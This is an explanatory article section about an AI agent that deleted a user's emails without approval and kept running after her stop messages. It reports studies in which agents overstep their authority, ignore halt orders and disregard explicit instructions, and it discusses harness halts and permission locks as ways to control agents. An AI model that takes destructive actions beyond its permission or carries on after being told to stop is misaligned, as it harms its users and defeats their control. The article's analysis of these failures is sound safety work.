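*Governance Decay* (2026) found no sign in one model, GLM, that a long context also weakens a rule that is still there. GLM never broke the rule when it was visible, even in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when a summary left the rule out, and in none when the researchers put it back into the same summary.

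Summaries also seem to lose rules more often than tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

The agent's later answer to Yue doesn't rule out her explanation. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her question put the rule back into the context, so the agent could have agreed with her even if the rule had been missing while it was deleting.

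### What happened to the stop messages

OpenClaw's harness could end a run immediately, but only if the user sent a recognised stop command. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, these commands were "/stop" and messages consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages qualified. The harness would not have ended the run for "STOP OPENCLAW", although it would have for "STOP" alone.

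The developers then added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. They also added "do not do that", according to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). These are the three phrases Yue used, so her experience probably prompted the additions, although it isn't clear which version she was running.

If the harness didn't recognise Yue's messages, the model may not have received them while it was deleting emails, because OpenClaw can queue messages during a run. If OpenClaw instead added them to the context, the model kept deleting emails after receiving three orders to stop.

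Some models carry on after being told to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check a server's disk space, memory and workload, then ordered them to halt once they had run one or two commands. The order appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. In all 20 runs where the order came as a message, the agents acknowledged it and finished the task anyway. They never mentioned the order when it came in command output.

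On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs, so this behaviour depends on the model. All three models are old, and the results don't show how often current agents ignore such orders.

### The stop-signal task

Slow stopping is one of several human problems that resemble the incident. Psychologists measure it with the stop-signal task, in which a person presses a left or right key as quickly as possible when an arrow appears. On some trials, a tone sounds shortly after the arrow, and the person has to avoid pressing the key.

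In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan described this as a race. A going process starts with the arrow, and a stopping process starts with the tone. The person presses the key if going finishes first:

time to go < delay before the tone + time to stop

Suppose the tone sounds 250 milliseconds after the arrow and the person takes 220 milliseconds to stop. They finish stopping 470 milliseconds after the arrow, so they hold back any press that would have come later. Someone who takes 320 milliseconds to stop can hold back only presses that would have come after 570 milliseconds, so they will make more mistakes.

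Researchers can't time a successful stop directly, because the person does nothing, so they adjust the delay until the person stops on half the trials. Going and stopping are then equally likely to finish first, so the stopping time is roughly the time the person usually takes to press minus the delay. If someone usually takes 500 milliseconds to press and stops half the time with a delay of 280, their stopping time is about 220. People with OCD or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder take longer to stop on average, but someone who misses some of the tones can also look slow to stop.

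### Which human failures fit

Another possible comparison is utilization behaviour, in which people with brain damage, usually in the frontal lobes, use objects in view whether or not the situation calls for it. In one case, an examiner put a toothbrush, toothpaste and a box of tissues in front of a 72-year-old man. Before anyone had told him to do anything, he brushed his teeth and picked up a tissue as if to blow his nose. The only reason he could give was that he had wanted to use the objects.

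The table compares four human failures with the two parts of the incident.

| | Deleting without approval | Continuing after the stop messages |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting an instruction | Fits best, if the summary dropped the rule | Poor fit: Yue had only just sent the messages |
| Continuous perseveration, like the factory worker's circles | Poor fit: the agent started something it should not have started | Poor fit: the agent varied its commands and spared emails on a "keep list" |
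| Slow stopping | Does not fit: Yue had not yet told it to stop | Could explain a command already running, but not two more minutes of new ones |
| Utilization behaviour | Poor fit: Wang's agent had the same delete tool before compaction and never used it | Poor fit: the agent was working through a task, not using whatever was available |

Even the best match is imperfect, because a person who has forgotten an instruction may remember it later without help, while a rule that is no longer in an agent's context returns only if something puts it back, such as a message, a file or the harness.

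If the model read Yue's messages, the closest human case is Baddeley's patient, who kept cutting string while saying he knew he wasn't supposed to. No disorder fits if the messages never reached the model. The stopping process in the race would then never have started, just as it wouldn't in a person who didn't hear the tone.

Researchers have also studied whether models actively resist being shut down, but nothing in Yue's account suggests that her agent did.

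Repeating Wang's experiment with stop messages could separate the remaining explanations. The harness would hold the messages in a queue in some runs and add them to the context before the next command in others. If the agent stopped whenever it received the messages, engineers would need to fix the delivery. If it carried on after receiving them, the problem would be in how the model treats them.

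### Exceeded limits and ignored corrections

An agent can go beyond its instructions even when it still has them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and developed them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority if it posts there from the user's account.

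The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one combination using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. Every task included a pressure that might lead an agent to overstep, such as a vague request or an expired instruction, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The study did not measure whether agents obeyed orders to stop.

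More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking helped, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they are less likely to overstep. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after overstepping.

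*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. The search found 16,118 such episodes, and in 38.33% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents ignored requests, such as to mark a task as done only after the developer approved it, even when the developer objected repeatedly.

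Only 1,504 episodes in the study had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The logs don't show how the episodes without a visible resolution ended, so we can't calculate from them how often agents ignored corrections.

The language model attributed only 4.30% of these episodes to lost context, compared with 36.49% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. These figures are rough, since the model's labels for the cause matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. Many of the sessions may also have been too short for compaction. Still, preserving rules in summaries would probably prevent only some of the failures developers complain about.

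### A goal that someone else can withdraw

The only reason for Yue's agent to stop deleting emails was that Yue, who owned the inbox, didn't want them deleted. Its commands seemed to be working, and there was more old email to delete. It didn't get negative feedback, as subjects do in a card-sorting test, and its reward hadn't become worthless, as the reward does in a devaluation test.

An AI agent that carries on after being told to stop has no real counterpart among the patients. An examiner can withdraw an instruction during a test, but nobody else can cancel a patient's own wish to feel clean. An employee is a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues quote a legal definition of agency in which one person acts on behalf of the principal, who delegates the work, and is "subject to the principal's control".

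An agent therefore needs both flexibility and a way to tell whose instructions count. It should obey an order to stop from Yue, but not one written in an email in her inbox. Munirathinam's agents may likewise have been right to ignore a halt order at the end of a command's output, since models are trained to distrust orders that arrive that way.

In another of Munirathinam's experiments, a server displayed a notice telling AI agents to withdraw. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when it had no other information. When its instructions stated that the owner had authorised the work, it continued in four of the five runs, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. If the owner really had authorised the work, GPT-4o was arguably right to continue, and counting only how often each model stopped would wrongly rate it as the less controllable of the two.

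When the right person changes a request, the agent still has to work out how the change affects what it has already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. The agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or gave answers that no longer matched the request.

### Ending the run from outside

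A halt in the harness doesn't depend on the model understanding or accepting an order. Munirathinam tested a harness that ended the run when it detected the halt order, and this worked in all 120 runs across six models. When the agents had to stop themselves on the same task, they did so in 23% of runs. The harness's perfect score is unsurprising, because it only had to detect a fixed marker, but that reliability is the main argument for this kind of halt.

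The harness still has to recognise the order. If it ended a run whenever a message contained the word "stop", a request to find the nearest bus stop would end it too. If it accepted only exact phrases, it would miss some orders typed in a hurry. A stop button avoids this problem, and OpenClaw's web interface had one, but Yue was using a chat app. The harness must also stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's "/stop" command clears queued messages and ends any other agents the run has launched.

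An immediate halt can leave work half done. If an agent replacing a website is stopped after taking down the old version but before putting up the new one, the site is left offline. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt orders lets an agent finish the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state. A harness could allow a few seconds for this and then end the run. For an agent deleting emails, though, an immediate halt is usually better. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) points out that aborting a model and starting again also loses useful context.

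Keeping the old context is also risky, because if a summary still lists deleting emails as the next step, the agent may resume when someone tells it to continue, as Wang's agent sometimes did. After a halt, the harness should therefore record that the user has cancelled the task and remove it from the to-do list.

A halt also can't restore what the agent has already deleted, and it helps only if someone is watching. For actions that are hard to undo, the harness can instead check for permission beforehand. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) argues that the surrounding system, not the agent, should decide whether a new action is allowed. OpenClaw's harness could have kept the delete command locked until Yue approved a list of emails, and the lock would have held even if the summary had left out her instruction. Too many requests for approval would make an agent tiresome to use, and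 people might start approving them without reading, but Yue would have had to approve only one.
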